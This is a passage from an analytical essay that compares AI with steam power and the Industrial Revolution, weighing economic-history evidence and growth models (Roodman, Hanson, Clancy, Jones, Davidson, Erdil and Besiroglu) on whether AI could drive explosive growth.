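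They conclude that the effects will be gradual even if AI's abilities advance rapidly. For the same reason, they doubt that an AI able to improve its own design would become superintelligent. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a rival forecast of imminent superintelligence, considers self-improvement the central disagreement and was surprised that they said so little about it. In a footnote, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves such self-improvement.

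Narayanan and Kapoor describe the core of their thesis as a very weak claim, almost a tautology. That is fair for the sequence of steps, since hardly anyone denies that firms must adopt a technology before it changes the economy. But we can't infer from the sequence how long each step takes. Their prediction that the process will take decades is based on earlier technologies, and it holds only if AI faces similar delays.

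### Existing networks and self-installation

AI's delays may be shorter than those of steam, which needed engines, railways and coal supplies, and electricity, which needed power stations and wiring. Fang, Tao and Li (2025) point out in *Closer to Language than Steam* that AI travels over existing digital networks, so a new model can reach millions of people within days. They note that ChatGPT had more than 100 million users two months after its launch.

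Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the two-month figure counts curious people trying a new app, and that ChatGPT apparently took another year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million. They accept that instant access removed one source of delay, but think it made adoption only slightly faster. They think adoption feels much faster because people must now decide about each new ability as soon as it appears, whereas early internet users had years to get used to the idea while prices fell.

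AI may also spread faster than electricity did because it can do part of its own installation. An AI agent that reads and edits files can write the software that links it to a company's records, draft the instructions for staff and test the result, whereas a dynamo could not help redesign a factory. If reorganisation caused most of the delay in the past, AI's help with it should speed adoption.

So far, AI helps with only some of the work needed to install it. OpenAI sends its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, where they work directly with farmers to fit AI to the job. An agent can connect two databases, but it can't make a hospital's insurers accept the risk or persuade two departments to merge. I therefore expect the argument that AI can install itself to hold best in software and worst in medicine or air traffic control.

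*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may well be gradual at first, but argues that this would not show that AI belongs in the same category as earlier technologies. Crafts's figures for steam give this argument some support, since steam's contribution to growth was ten times as large in 1830–1850 as in 1800–1830.

### Code, profits and revenue

Rapid change should be most likely in software, because programmers took up AI early and their work is already digital. In one experiment that Baily and colleagues cite, programmers with an AI assistant finished a task almost 56% faster. The effect on finished products is smaller. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found increases of up to 180% in coding activity but only 30% in software releases, and no increase in downloads. Someone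 still has to decide what to build, check it and find users for it. Even so, a 30% rise in releases is large for a technology this new.

Large companies show a similar gap between use and results. In its August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%.

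Revenue is the best evidence for the other side. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025 (Sherwood News, 2026, *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*). In August 2026 The Business Times put it above $40 billion, and Reuters, citing one source, put rival Anthropic's above $65 billion. Customers probably wouldn't pay this much for a novelty they had stopped using. But revenue only measures what they spend on AI, not what they gain from it.

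Even together, these sums come to only about a third of 1% of annual American output, and some of the money comes from other countries. Steam engines earned about 0.4% of British national income between 1800 and 1830, when steam was adding 0.02 percentage points a year to growth. The comparison is rough, since a company's sales are not the same as the income from a stock of engines. But it suggests that weak productivity figures today are compatible with a very large effect later, as they were in 1830.

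On present evidence, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the use of AI is well ahead of its results, even in software. Their claim that those results will take decades is less certain. The delay before results was shorter for electricity than for steam, and shorter again for computing. AI revenue would also soon make up a much larger share of the economy if it keeps growing at its current pace.

### A new method of invention

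All of this treats AI as a tool for producing goods and services, like the steam engine. Crafts came to think this was the wrong part of the Industrial Revolution to compare with AI. In *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (2021), he argues that the essence of the Industrial Revolution was the "invention of a new method of invention". Productivity did not grow rapidly at the time, but technological progress became faster in the long run.

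A better way of inventing can eventually enlarge the economy more than a better tool does. Suppose AI makes every office 10% more productive over ten years and then has no further effect. The economy ends up 10% larger than it would have been and stays that way. Suppose instead that AI makes research more fruitful, so that productivity grows by 1.5% a year rather than 1%. The economy takes about twenty years to gain the same 10%, but after fifty years it is 28% larger than it would have been, and the gap is still growing.

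The historian Joel Mokyr argues that the new method was an exchange between theory and practice. People who studied how nature works drew on the experience of craftsmen and engineers, who in turn used their findings. In his account, earlier bursts of invention died out because this exchange was missing.

Koschnick (2026), in *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?*, made the first quantitative test of this idea, using short patent descriptions and about 300,000 English book titles, which were often as long as a short abstract, from 1600 to 1800. Koschnick used a language model trained on historical text to measure how innovative each work was, by comparing it with earlier and later works in its field, and how much it drew on other fields. In the early seventeenth century, works that borrowed across the line between theory and practice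 were as innovative as others in their field or less so. From around 1740, such works tended to be more innovative. Borrowing from unrelated subjects such as poetry and drama showed no such pattern.

These results are correlations between texts, so they can't show that the exchange of ideas caused economic growth. But the timing fits Mokyr's account well. It also fits Crafts's finding that steam contributed almost nothing to growth before 1830, so a wider change in how people invented things could explain some of the growth before then.

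AI used in research is therefore a closer parallel to the Industrial Revolution than AI used in offices. Baily and colleagues compare generative AI with the microscope, which made research more productive, and find suggestive evidence that it does the same. Crafts says that AI "may be the basis for a Fourth Industrial Revolution" if it raises the productivity of research and development. This claim is larger than the phrase usually implies, because it concerns the pace of all later invention, including, on some accounts, that of better AI.

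One weakness of the parallel is that AI's ideas still need physical testing. In Mokyr's account, ideas became useful because people tried them out in workshops and used the results to refine theory. If an AI proposes a thousand new materials, somebody still has to make them and see whether they work. Narayanan and Kapoor add that competition in science can turn AI's help into an arms race, in which researchers produce more but society benefits no more than before.

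### Objections to the category

The term "general-purpose technology" is looser than its criteria suggest. ITIF, an American technology-policy think tank, counts about half a dozen major ones in modern times in *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025). Baily and colleagues reproduce a list of sixteen, running from the domestication of plants to the internet. Their list includes the factory system and lean production, which are ways of organising work. It also separates the railway from the steam engine, although Crafts treats early railways as one of steam's uses. Even the light bulb, which Baily and colleagues give as an example of an invention with a limited effect, created enough demand for electricity to lead to central power stations.

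In *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021) propose calling AI a "large technical system" rather than a general-purpose technology. Historians of technology use that term for systems such as power grids, in which equipment, companies and rules depend on one another. The term fits AI's reliance on chips, data centres and a few large suppliers, but it offers less guidance than the general-purpose label on when productivity should rise.

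A more serious difficulty for forecasters is that economists usually identify general-purpose technologies in hindsight. The definition Crafts uses requires that a technology "eventually comes to be widely used", which nobody can check at the start. The list of past examples therefore leaves out inventions that looked equally promising but stalled, so the average delay among the successes is little help in estimating AI's chances of becoming one.

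Steam would have been hard to classify as a general-purpose technology early on. In 1800 Britain's steam engines supplied 35,000 horsepower, less than a third as much as its water wheels. Even in 1870, a century after Watt's patent, almost half of all steam power was used in mining and cotton textiles, while farming and most services had barely begun to use it.

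## The argument that growth has sped up before

Steam's slow start is a reason to be patient with AI's productivity figures. People who expect AI to do far more than steam did often point to something else, the growth rate of the whole economy, which rose sharply across the Industrial Revolution. Their argument has three steps:

1. The growth of world output rose about tenfold, from roughly 0.3% a year to 3%.
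2. So a tenfold rise in growth is possible.
3. So nobody should dismiss the idea that AI could raise growth tenfold again, to something near 30% a year.

Davidson (2021) used this argument in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* when assessing how likely growth above 30% a year is by 2100. Ajeya Cotra, Davidson's colleague at Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that makes world output grow by 20–30% a year. Her definition is easier to check than Karnofsky's comparison with past revolutions, but it leaves out any transformation that doesn't raise output, including human extinction.

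Growth of 30% a year is far outside anything on record. China's income per head grew by 8.1% a year from 1978 to 2022, and Tooze's *Modern growth surges* quotes the economist Branko Milanović as saying that so many people have never gained so much over so long a period. Income doubles in about nine years at China's rate, and in less than three at 30%. China could also copy machines and methods from richer countries, which the richest countries can't do.

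### How fast the economy used to grow

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) studies estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The earliest is four million people multiplied by $400 each, the income that the economic historian Angus Maddison took as subsistence. The next is for 5,000 years later. Most people lived barely above subsistence until about 1800, so estimating output before then mostly means estimating population. Ancient China and Rome held censuses, but elsewhere scholars often have to guess. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled a standard set of population figures, half-jokingly admitted that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

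The size of the acceleration depends heavily on the period and the measure. Halperin's *Macrohistory in Six Facts* describes growth rising from 0.01% a year to 0.1% around 1750, 1% around 1870 and 2% today. Clancy's *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?* (2026) uses figures for Britain alone.

| Source | Measure | Slow period | Fast period | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
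| Davidson | World output | 0.3% a year | 3% | 10-fold |
| Clancy | British output per head | 0.07% (1252–1652) | 1.02% (1850–1913) | 15-fold |
| Roodman | World output | 0.05% (10,000 BCE–1820) | 2.3% (1820–2019) | 45-fold |
| Halperin | Output per head | 0.01% (before about 1750) | 2% (today) | 200-fold |

The rates in Roodman's row are averages calculated from his totals of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, $741 billion in 1820 and $73.6 trillion in 2019, all in 1990 dollars.

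Growth certainly did speed up, whichever row is most accurate. Benjamin Jones, an economist who reviewed Davidson's report, relies on an argument by Lant Pritchett that depends little on early data. People below a certain income starve. Average income in the United States is now about 100 times that minimum, and at 2% growth a year, income takes about 230 years to rise a hundredfold. If incomes had always grown that fast, Americans would have been on the edge of starvation in the 1790s, and their ancestors could not have survived. Growth in income per head must therefore have been close to zero for most of history.

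It is less clear how abruptly growth rose. Clark, in *The Industrial Revolution*, finds that efficiency growth in England went from close to zero to close to 1% a year, seemingly within 50 years of 1800. That looks like a break with the past. Bouscasse and colleagues found a slower rise, to only about half Clark's rate after 1810, which looks more like a gradual acceleration. Forecasters have based a different projection on each account.

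### Separate growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson divides history into growth modes, long periods that each have a typical growth rate. Within a mode growth stays roughly constant, and it jumps when the next mode begins. In *How Far Will We Fall?* he starts the sequence long before there were people:

| Mode | Time to double | Length of the mode | Number of doublings | Speed-up over the previous mode |
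|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genomes | 400 million years | 4 billion years | 10 | |
| Brains | 35 million years | 500 million years | 14 | 11-fold |
| Foragers | 250,000 years | 2 million years | 8 | 140-fold |
| Farmers | 1,000 years | 8,000 years | 8 | 250-fold |
| Industry | 20 years | 140 years so far | 7 so far | 50-fold |

The last two columns, calculated by dividing Hanson's figures, show how he uses the past to make a forecast. Earlier modes lasted between 8 and 14 doublings. Industry has had 7, so if it follows the same pattern, it has between 20 and 140 years left. Hanson expects a new mode roughly within the next century, probably caused by AI or some other kind of digital mind, with the economy doubling every month or less. If the next speed-up is within the range of the earlier ones, the new doubling time could be anywhere from a month to two years, so his forecast is at the fast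 end of what his own numbers imply. Growth of 30% a year, at which output doubles every 2.6 years, would be a smaller speed-up than any in the table.

Four transitions are very few to extrapolate from, and Hanson's measure of growth changes along the way, from the size of genomes to the size of brains to the size of economies. Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, sees no very strong reason to expect growth modes to follow any pattern in their timing or speed, but he regards Hanson's projection as a reasonable best guess about what happens if they do.

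This reading fits the last 150 years well. American output per head has grown by about 2% a year throughout, apart from a temporary dip in the Great Depression, and steady growth is what one would expect in the middle of a growth mode. But this also means we couldn't tell from recent growth figures if the mode were about to end.

### One accelerating curve

Roodman fitted a single curve to the whole record. On this reading, growth has tended to rise with the size of the economy since farming began, and the Industrial Revolution was a particularly steep part of a curve that was already rising.

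The economist Michael Kremer explained in 1993 why size might matter. A larger population has more ideas, the ideas raise output, and the extra output feeds a still larger population. In Roodman's numerical example, an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and it produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Twice the workers with twice the equipment and skills produce twice as much, and the better technology doubles that again, so output rises to 4. Now the economy has four times as much to invest, so each input grows by 4 units instead of 1, from 2 to 6. Tripling every input multiplies output by nine, to 36, compared with a fourfold increase in the first generation.

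The general form of such a curve, with Y for output and t for time in years, is

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, which is aY^b. If b is zero, the growth rate is constant and output grows exponentially, like money at fixed interest. If b is greater than zero, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. Gathering the Ys on one side and integrating from today's output, Y₀, gives

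Y^(−b) = Y₀^(−b) − abt

The right-hand side shrinks steadily and reaches zero when t = 1/(abY₀^b). The left-hand side approaches zero only as Y grows without limit. Since aY₀^b is today's growth rate, output becomes infinite after

1/(b × current growth rate) years

With initial growth of 3% and b = 0.5, output in the model becomes infinite after 1/(0.5 × 0.03), or about 67 years. Growth doubles each time output quadruples, so each quadrupling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes 33 years, the second 17 and the third 8, and infinitely many fit into 67 years. Growth passes 30% in year 60, when output is a hundred times its present level.

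Roodman's fitted curve reaches infinity in about 2047. He also built a version that adds random shocks, such as plagues and wars, and ran it thousands of times. Output reached infinity by 3000 BCE in some runs and still had not by 5000 CE in others. When the runs started from actual 2019 output, the median date was again 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Davidson, in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, notes that the model gives a 50% chance of growth of at least 30% a year by 2043.

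In the model, the chance that output never explodes is 1 in 10^69. No evidence about human history could justify that much confidence. Roodman explains in a note that his calculations allow for random events and imprecise estimates, but not for the possibility that he has chosen the wrong kind of model, which is the main concern.

A good fit to past data is weak evidence. A commenter in the *Does economic history point toward a singularity* discussion points out that any curve, even the Manhattan skyline, fits the data if an error term absorbs every discrepancy. The fit is informative only if the leftover errors look random. Roodman tested this by fitting his model only to the data before a given date and then comparing its predictions with what happened next. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated histories that began in 1700. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above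 the 90th percentile, even though the model by then took account of the earlier growth. All four results since 1990 were low relative to the model's predictions. The nineteenth century therefore looks like a real break, which favours Hanson's reading, and recent growth has been slower than the curve predicts.

AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* reports a very crude analysis in which the Industrial Revolution falls almost exactly on the long-run trend. The analysis used a logarithmic graph, on which large departures from a trend can look small. But a sudden surge doesn't rule out a single process. *Was the Industrial Revolution inevitable?* describes a model by the economist Charles Jones in which one unchanging process of invention produces very slow growth for a long time and then a surge that seems to come from nowhere.

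### What infinite output can mean

No economy can produce an infinite amount, so the curve must stop applying at some point. Most economists have avoided the problem by building their models differently. Robert Solow, whose model became the standard one, assumed that technology improves at a constant rate for reasons outside the model, which leads the economy to settle into steady growth. Roodman objects that richer societies spend more on research, so it is implausible that wealth has no effect on the pace of invention.

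Roodman thinks the prediction of infinite output is a sign that the model leaves out something that will eventually matter. For example, new inventions take time to spread, and any such delay would keep output finite, though it could still become enormous. He also tried a version in which production uses up natural resources. Output soared, resources ran down, and then output collapsed. He hopes this version is unrealistic, but it shows that the same feedback can end in a crash as easily as in abundance. He concludes that the human economy is unstable over the long run and that the range of possible futures is wide.

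That conclusion is reasonable but much weaker than a forecast. The curve is certain to fail before 2047, but we can't tell from it whether it will fail when growth reaches 5%, 30% or 300%.

### The slowdown since the 1960s

One such curve has already failed. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted one to world population and, apparently as a joke, predicted that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote in 2020.

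Growth in world output has slowed less than population growth, partly because China and other poor countries were catching up. But it has not sped up as the curve requires. Two points on Roodman's line, $500 trillion ten years before the curve's end date and $30.7 quadrillion one year before it, imply that b is about 0.56. With 28 years left in 2019, the formula then gives growth of about 6% a year. World output actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is less than 4% a year. A forecast that simply extends the curve therefore starts from a growth rate that is already too high.

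Davidson replies that one step in Kremer's argument no longer holds. For most of history, people had more children when output rose. In the demographic transition, people in richer countries began to have fewer, so more output no longer led to more people. Ideas also become harder to find as the easy ones run out, and in the models Davidson finds most plausible, the population has to grow just to keep growth steady. Those models therefore account for both the long acceleration up to the nineteenth century and the steady growth since about 1880. A commenter on *Modeling the human trajectory* adds that Kremer adjusted his own model to allow for the change in family size.

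The reply explains the slowdown well, but it also means that the historical trend can't simply be extrapolated. If growth accelerated because population responded to output, and population no longer does, then the trend gives no reason to expect another acceleration. It would resume only if something replaced the missing population growth. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 written debate with Clancy, Tamay Besiroglu argues that AI could do this, because companies can build computers far faster than people can raise workers. He may be right, but this is a claim about AI that history can't settle.

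The same link between people and ideas can also slow growth. Hanson expects falling fertility to shrink the population and innovation to fall even faster, so he now doubts that the industrial mode will last unless machines that can do nearly all human jobs arrive first.

So far AI has not visibly changed the growth trend. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows twelve indicators of explosive growth, and as of 1 July 2026 the lab saw no decisive evidence of such growth.

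### Clancy's test

Even if the slowdown can be explained, the original argument still assumes that a tenfold rise today would be comparable to the tenfold rise of the Industrial Revolution. The economist Matt Clancy considers that comparison misleading.

People who find 20% or 30% growth unbelievable often hear that someone in the 1700s would have found modern growth equally unbelievable. Clancy replies that a person in 1700 had already lived through single years of fast growth, though not a lasting run of them. British output per head grew by an average of 0.07% a year between 1252 and 1652, but it swung so widely that years with growth of at least 0.7%, ten times the average, were relatively common. Today a single year of growth at ten times the long-run world average is much rarer.

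Clancy then compares the Industrial Revolution's rise in growth with those yearly swings. Growth rose from 0.07% to 1.02% a year, and he expresses that rise in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely figures vary around their average. He then asks how large a rise would be equally unusual in a modern economy.

To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose growth in the old economy typically strayed 4 percentage points from its average. A lasting rise of 1 point would then equal a quarter of a typical swing. If growth in a modern economy typically strays by 2 points, the equivalent rise is half a point, from 2% to 2.5%. Using the real figures, Clancy finds that an acceleration like that of the Industrial Revolution would raise growth in the richest economies to around 2.8% a year, which would be a great economic success but less than a tenth of 30%.

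Yearly variation is probably the wrong yardstick, though, because a good harvest raises output for one year, while industrialisation raised growth for generations. One could instead compare averages over long periods, in which good and bad years largely cancel out. If each year's swing is independent of the last, a 64-year average varies only an eighth as much as a single year does. In the invented example, the typical swing in this average is half a point for the old economy and a quarter of a point for the modern one. The 1-point rise now equals two typical swings instead of a quarter of one, so the Industrial Revolution looks far more extraordinary. But two typical swings in the modern economy still come to half a point, so the modern equivalent is 2.5%, as before.

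This calculation overstates how much long-run averages varied if swings in the old economy tended to reverse themselves, as they would when a normal harvest followed a bad one or when population growth offset a gain in income. If those averages varied by only a tenth of a percentage point, the rise of 1 point equalled ten typical swings, and ten modern swings would take growth to 4.5%. Errors in the historical estimates also make the old economy look more erratic than it was, and so make the Industrial Revolution look less unusual. Correcting for either problem raises the modern equivalent above 2.8%, though neither correction obviously brings it near 30%.

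A more basic problem is that the size of past swings is weak evidence about what could cause growth in future. Modern economies are steadier partly because few people depend on the harvest. If they became steadier still, Clancy's method would give a figure even lower than 2.8%, yet AI would be no worse at research or factory work. His test is good evidence that a second tenfold rise would be less ordinary than "growth rose tenfold before" makes it sound, but it does not set an upper limit on what AI could do.

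### Jones's review and Davidson's replies

Benjamin Jones accepts that growth accelerated enormously but finds it "tenuous" to infer from this that 30% growth is plausible. The ratio of modern to early growth depends on the early rate, which nobody knows well. If early growth was 0.3%, modern growth of 3% is ten times as high. If it was 0.03%, the ratio is a hundred, and the same reasoning would make 300% growth plausible. If it was zero, the ratio is infinite. In each case growth rose by about 3 percentage points, so Jones thinks history shows only that it can rise by about that much. A second rise of that size would bring growth to 6%.

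Davidson agrees that this weakens the argument, but responds with a story about two economists in 1600. One says that growth has already risen from 0.03% to 0.3%, so another tenfold rise is conceivable. The other replies, as Jones does, that growth has only ever risen by about 0.3 percentage points, and says it is crazy to imagine an economy growing at 3%, because it would double in 25 years. Growth did later reach about 3%, as the first economist had thought possible.

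Davidson's story is a good reply to anyone who rejects 30% growth merely because it sounds crazy. It is less useful for predicting what will happen, because Davidson could choose a date after which growth did rise tenfold. Two economists could have had the same conversation in 1900. By Halperin's figures, growth had by then risen from 0.1% to 1%. The bold economist would have told the cautious one to take 10% seriously, but growth rose only to 2% and stayed there.

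Davidson also proposes a rule to keep the ratio from becoming arbitrarily large. The early rate must be one that societies sustained while world output doubled several times in a row, which excludes a rate of zero. The rule still allows large ratios. In Hanson's account, the farming economy doubled about eight times at roughly 0.07% a year, and the growth rate then rose fiftyfold with industry.

Jones then says that 30% growth would make income per head about 700 times higher after 25 years, which he rounds to 1,000. All of history has brought Americans to only 100 times the starvation level. Davidson replies that for most of history better technology supported more people instead of making people richer, so income per head understates past progress. He prefers to say that ten years of 30% growth would produce roughly as much technological progress as the last hundred years did. Jones concedes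 that he may have overstated the point.

Jones and Davidson disagree more about practical obstacles. Jones points out that each doubling of productivity would probably need new equipment and infrastructure, as the change from horses to aeroplanes did, and that the owners of the old equipment and the workers trained on it would try to stop the change. Davidson suggests that output could rise a lot without much rebuilding. World output per head is about $10,000 a year, and some people already consume $1 million a year. If AI brought everyone up to that level in 18 years, growth would average about 30% a year. Jones answers that this is a different kind of growth, in which poor countries catch up with rich ones, and that corruption, conflict and insecure property rights have kept many from doing so. He sees no explanation of how AI would remove those obstacles.

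Jones's main reason for doubt is bottlenecks, tasks that limit total output because AI cannot do them or speed them up. He and Davidson each calculated the effect of AI becoming infinitely productive at half of all tasks. Jones found that income per head would rise by only 50%. Davidson found that output would quadruple, presumably because he assumed that plenty of one thing can more easily make up for a shortage of another. At 30% annual growth, the economy would reach Jones's limit in about eighteen months and Davidson's in about five years. Either way, the boom would be short unless AI also took over the remaining tasks.

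Jones and Davidson end up closer than they started. Jones allows that 30% growth for a limited period, such as a decade, is more plausible than growth that stays at 30%. After a century at that rate, people would be some 250 billion times richer. Davidson agrees that 30% growth becomes less plausible the longer it has to last.

### From possible to likely

The argument's conclusion depends on which feature of the earlier rise one expects to recur:

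| How to measure the earlier rise | The same rise starting from today |
|---|---|
| As a ratio, from 0.3% to 3% | Growth of 30% a year |
| In percentage points (Jones) | Growth of about 6% a year |
| In typical yearly swings (Clancy) | Growth of about 2.8% a year per head in the richest economies |
| As a change of growth mode (*How Far Will We Fall?*) | An economy that doubles every month or less |

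The precedent can rebut the claim that growth has always been about 2% and always will be, but it can't show that 30% growth is likely, because history alone gives no reason to prefer one row to another. Karnofsky uses it mainly to answer people who say that transformative AI would break a pattern of constant growth and therefore needs an exceptionally high standard of proof. Growth has been constant for only about 150 years, and Karnofsky thinks either Hanson's or Roodman's reading is enough to make another acceleration worth considering.

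In their debate, Clancy and Besiroglu agree that growth has accelerated greatly before and that this gives some reason to think it could happen again, but they disagree about how likely it is. They define explosive growth as at least ten times the average of the past century, sustained for a decade or more. Assuming AI automates most of the work people now do, Besiroglu puts the chance of explosive growth at 65%, and Clancy puts it at 10% to 20%. Their estimates differ because Besiroglu thinks AI could substitute for human workers almost completely, while Clancy expects the tasks AI can't do to hold growth back, as such tasks did through a century of earlier automation.

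## The argument that machines could replace labour as coal replaced land

The Industrial Revolution would be a better guide to AI if what caused growth to accelerate then were at work again, and one explanation of it makes that plausible. Before industrialisation, output depended heavily on land, which nobody could make more of. Growth took off as coal began to do what had required fields and forests. Today output depends heavily on labour, and the number of workers grows slowly at best. If AI can do their work, and companies can build as much of it as they can pay for, growth could take off in the same way.

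### Why fixed land kept people poor

Economists describe how inputs turn into output with a formula called a production function. A common one is

Y = A × Z^α × K^β × L^(1−α−β)

Y is output, Z is land, K is capital (tools, buildings and machines) and L is labour. A is productivity, which covers everything else that affects output, such as technology and laws. The exponents measure how much each input matters. They add up to 1, so doubling all three inputs doubles output.

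Land, however, can't double. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that its exponent in England was 0.54 before industrialisation. If the number of workers and the amount of capital both double on the same land, output rises by about 38% (a factor of 2^0.46). Twice as many people share that output, so each has 31% less. By 1860 the exponent had fallen to 0.29, and the same doubling would have raised output by 64% and left each person with 18% less. With an exponent of zero, a growing population would not make anyone poorer.

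A fall in this exponent therefore differs from an ordinary improvement in technology. Farming fed many more people per acre than hunting and gathering, but it left them just as dependent on land. In the Malthusian account, the population then grew until people were no better off than before.

### Evidence from English wages and rents

Nobody recorded productivity in medieval England, so Bouscasse and colleagues infer it from wages and population. They use the pay of unskilled building workers and, for the centuries before 1540, population estimates based on manorial records and tithing payments. Between 1300 and 1450, repeated plagues halved the population, and real wages rose substantially. As the population recovered, wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly back to their 1300 levels. If productivity had grown, the same number of workers on the same land would have earned more.

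The Black Death of 1348 also shows how strongly wages responded to a shortage of workers. Bouscasse and colleagues compare the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a law of 1351 tried to hold wages at their old level. They use that response to calculate the wage that population alone would predict, and attribute lasting differences from it to productivity. From about 1600, wages were persistently higher than predicted.

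For the period after 1760, the method needs more information, because rising wages could mean either higher productivity or less dependence on land. Rents help distinguish them. Workers and capital multiplied, which should have made land scarcer and raised rents sharply. Rents rose only modestly, so land must have become less important to production.

If Bouscasse and colleagues hold land's importance constant, productivity appears to grow by 16% per decade after 1800, compared with 5% in their main estimate, which lets land's importance fall. Roughly two-thirds of the apparent productivity growth therefore came from the economy becoming less dependent on land.

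They attribute the escape mainly to coal-fired steam engines, and reproduce figures by the historian E. A. Wrigley for energy use in England and Wales, in petajoules:

| Source of energy | 1560 | 1700 | 1800 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 6.9 | 84.0 | 408.7 | 1,689.1 |
| People, draught animals and firewood | 57.5 | 82.6 | 94.6 | 120.1 |
| Wind and water | 0.8 | 2.4 | 13.8 | 26.1 |

Everything in the middle row took up land, because people need food, animals need fodder and firewood comes from forests. The row's total grew by less than half between 1700 and 1850, while coal use grew twentyfold.

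The figures support the importance of coal better than that of steam. Coal already supplied half of all energy in 1700, long before Watt's engine, and people burned it mainly for heat. Steam added almost nothing to growth before 1830, by Crafts's estimates. Imported cotton probably also reduced the need for land, because it grew in other countries. Coal's replacement of land therefore looks more like a process that ran for over a century and then sped up than a sudden event around 1800.

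The split between productivity and land also depends on the model. Bouscasse and colleagues say the steam engine could count as higher productivity or as structural change, depending on how detailed the model is. Invention remains just as important under their result, which suggests that the inventions that mattered most were those that removed a limit on everything else.

### Labour as today's scarce input

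*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) puts labour's share of American GDP at around two-thirds. If labour's exponent in the production function is two-thirds and capital's is one-third, doubling the number of machines raises output by only 26%, because there are no more people to work with them. If AI could do everything that workers do, doubling machines and AI together would double output. Part of the extra output could pay for more machines and AI, and growth would depend on how fast the economy could build them.

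For this to happen, the AI sector would have to become most of the economy. The sector here means all the work that AI systems do directly, on a screen or through a robot. Its whole supply chain, from chip design and data-centre construction to electricity generation, would also have to run with little human labour. If AI did nearly all office work but every new data centre needed thousands of electricians, output would depend on the number of electricians. If AI ran without any people but remained a small industry, the rest of the economy would grow much as before.

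AI is growing fast but is still a small part of the economy, and there seems to be no careful estimate of how much labour its supply chain uses. The labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, has not fallen much in the 2020s. That is an important difference from industrial England, where land rents lagged far behind the growth of workers and capital.

The labour share may be a late indicator of automation, though. By Jones and Tonetti's measure, machines performed 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, yet capital's share of income rose only from 35% to 42%. Machines made the automated tasks so cheap that spending on them grew little, while employers kept paying people for the rest. The labour share can therefore stay stable despite extensive automation, and perhaps even when AI is close to removing the last limits on it.

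In England, land's exponent fell by a little under half in a century, and growth stayed far below 30% a year. If AI replaced only some labour, so that labour's importance fell by a similar amount, growth might rise noticeably without becoming explosive.

### Erdil and Besiroglu's case for explosive growth

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives three reasons why AI that can broadly replace workers might push economic growth to 30% a year.

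One argument is that replacing human labour with AI would restore the feedback between output and ideas that Kremer described, with AI workers in place of a growing population. Growth would then accelerate even though ideas get harder to find. On the estimates that Erdil and Besiroglu use, this acceleration would happen if doubling every input that people can expand raised output by about 60% or more.

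Their next reason is the speed at which companies could build AI workers, and it doesn't depend on new ideas at all. In their model, growth reaches 30% a year if the share of income that the economy saves and invests is at least

(cost of an AI worker ÷ $150,000)^0.7

Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost at about $15,000, based on the price of computing and an estimate of how much computing a human brain does. The economy would then need to save about 20% of its income, an ordinary rate for a Western country. If chips and machines wear out by 30% a year, the rate doubles to 40%, which some East Asian countries have managed. The estimate for the brain is very uncertain. If AI needed ten times as much computing, the cost would be $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced. They expect cheaper hardware to help, since its price was halving about every two and a half years,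 and at that pace a tenfold fall takes just over eight years.

They also argue that automation could cause a one-time, enormous increase in output. If that happened within a decade or so, growth would pass 30%, even if it later returned to normal.

One of the more compelling objections Erdil and Besiroglu discuss is that automation will be slow. AI might take over easy tasks soon but need vastly more computing and data for hard ones, such as general-purpose robotics. If output rose 10,000-fold over 80 years, growth would average 12% a year. They reply that forecasts of AI's computing needs don't support so long a delay, and that 30 to 40 years is about the slowest plausible case. That answers the objection only if the total gain is huge. Over 40 years, a 10,000-fold rise means average growth of 26% a year, but a hundredfold rise means only 12%.

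They add that growth would be uneven. Automating the last tasks would add the most value, because each had been holding back all the others, so most of the gain would come near the end. This is a good point if automation eventually becomes complete, but if it stopped at 90%, most of the gain would never arrive.

On regulation, Erdil and Besiroglu cite Britain's bans during the Industrial Revolution on skilled workers emigrating and manufacturers exporting machinery. People smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints anyway between the 1780s and the 1840s, and Britain eventually repealed the bans. This precedent suggests that governments struggle to hold back a very profitable technology. It may apply less well to AI while training requires huge data centres, which are harder to hide than blueprints. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge this, but expect better software to make training cheaper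 and control harder.

They conclude that the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century are about even.

### Bottlenecks

Much of the disagreement about these odds concerns bottlenecks, which were also Benjamin Jones's main reason for doubt in the exchange with Davidson. In a workshop with ten workers, for example, each product might require ten tasks that each take one worker a day, so the workshop makes one product a day. If a machine then does nine of the tasks free of charge and all ten workers switch to the remaining task, they make ten products a day. They can't make more than that, however good the machine becomes at its nine tasks.

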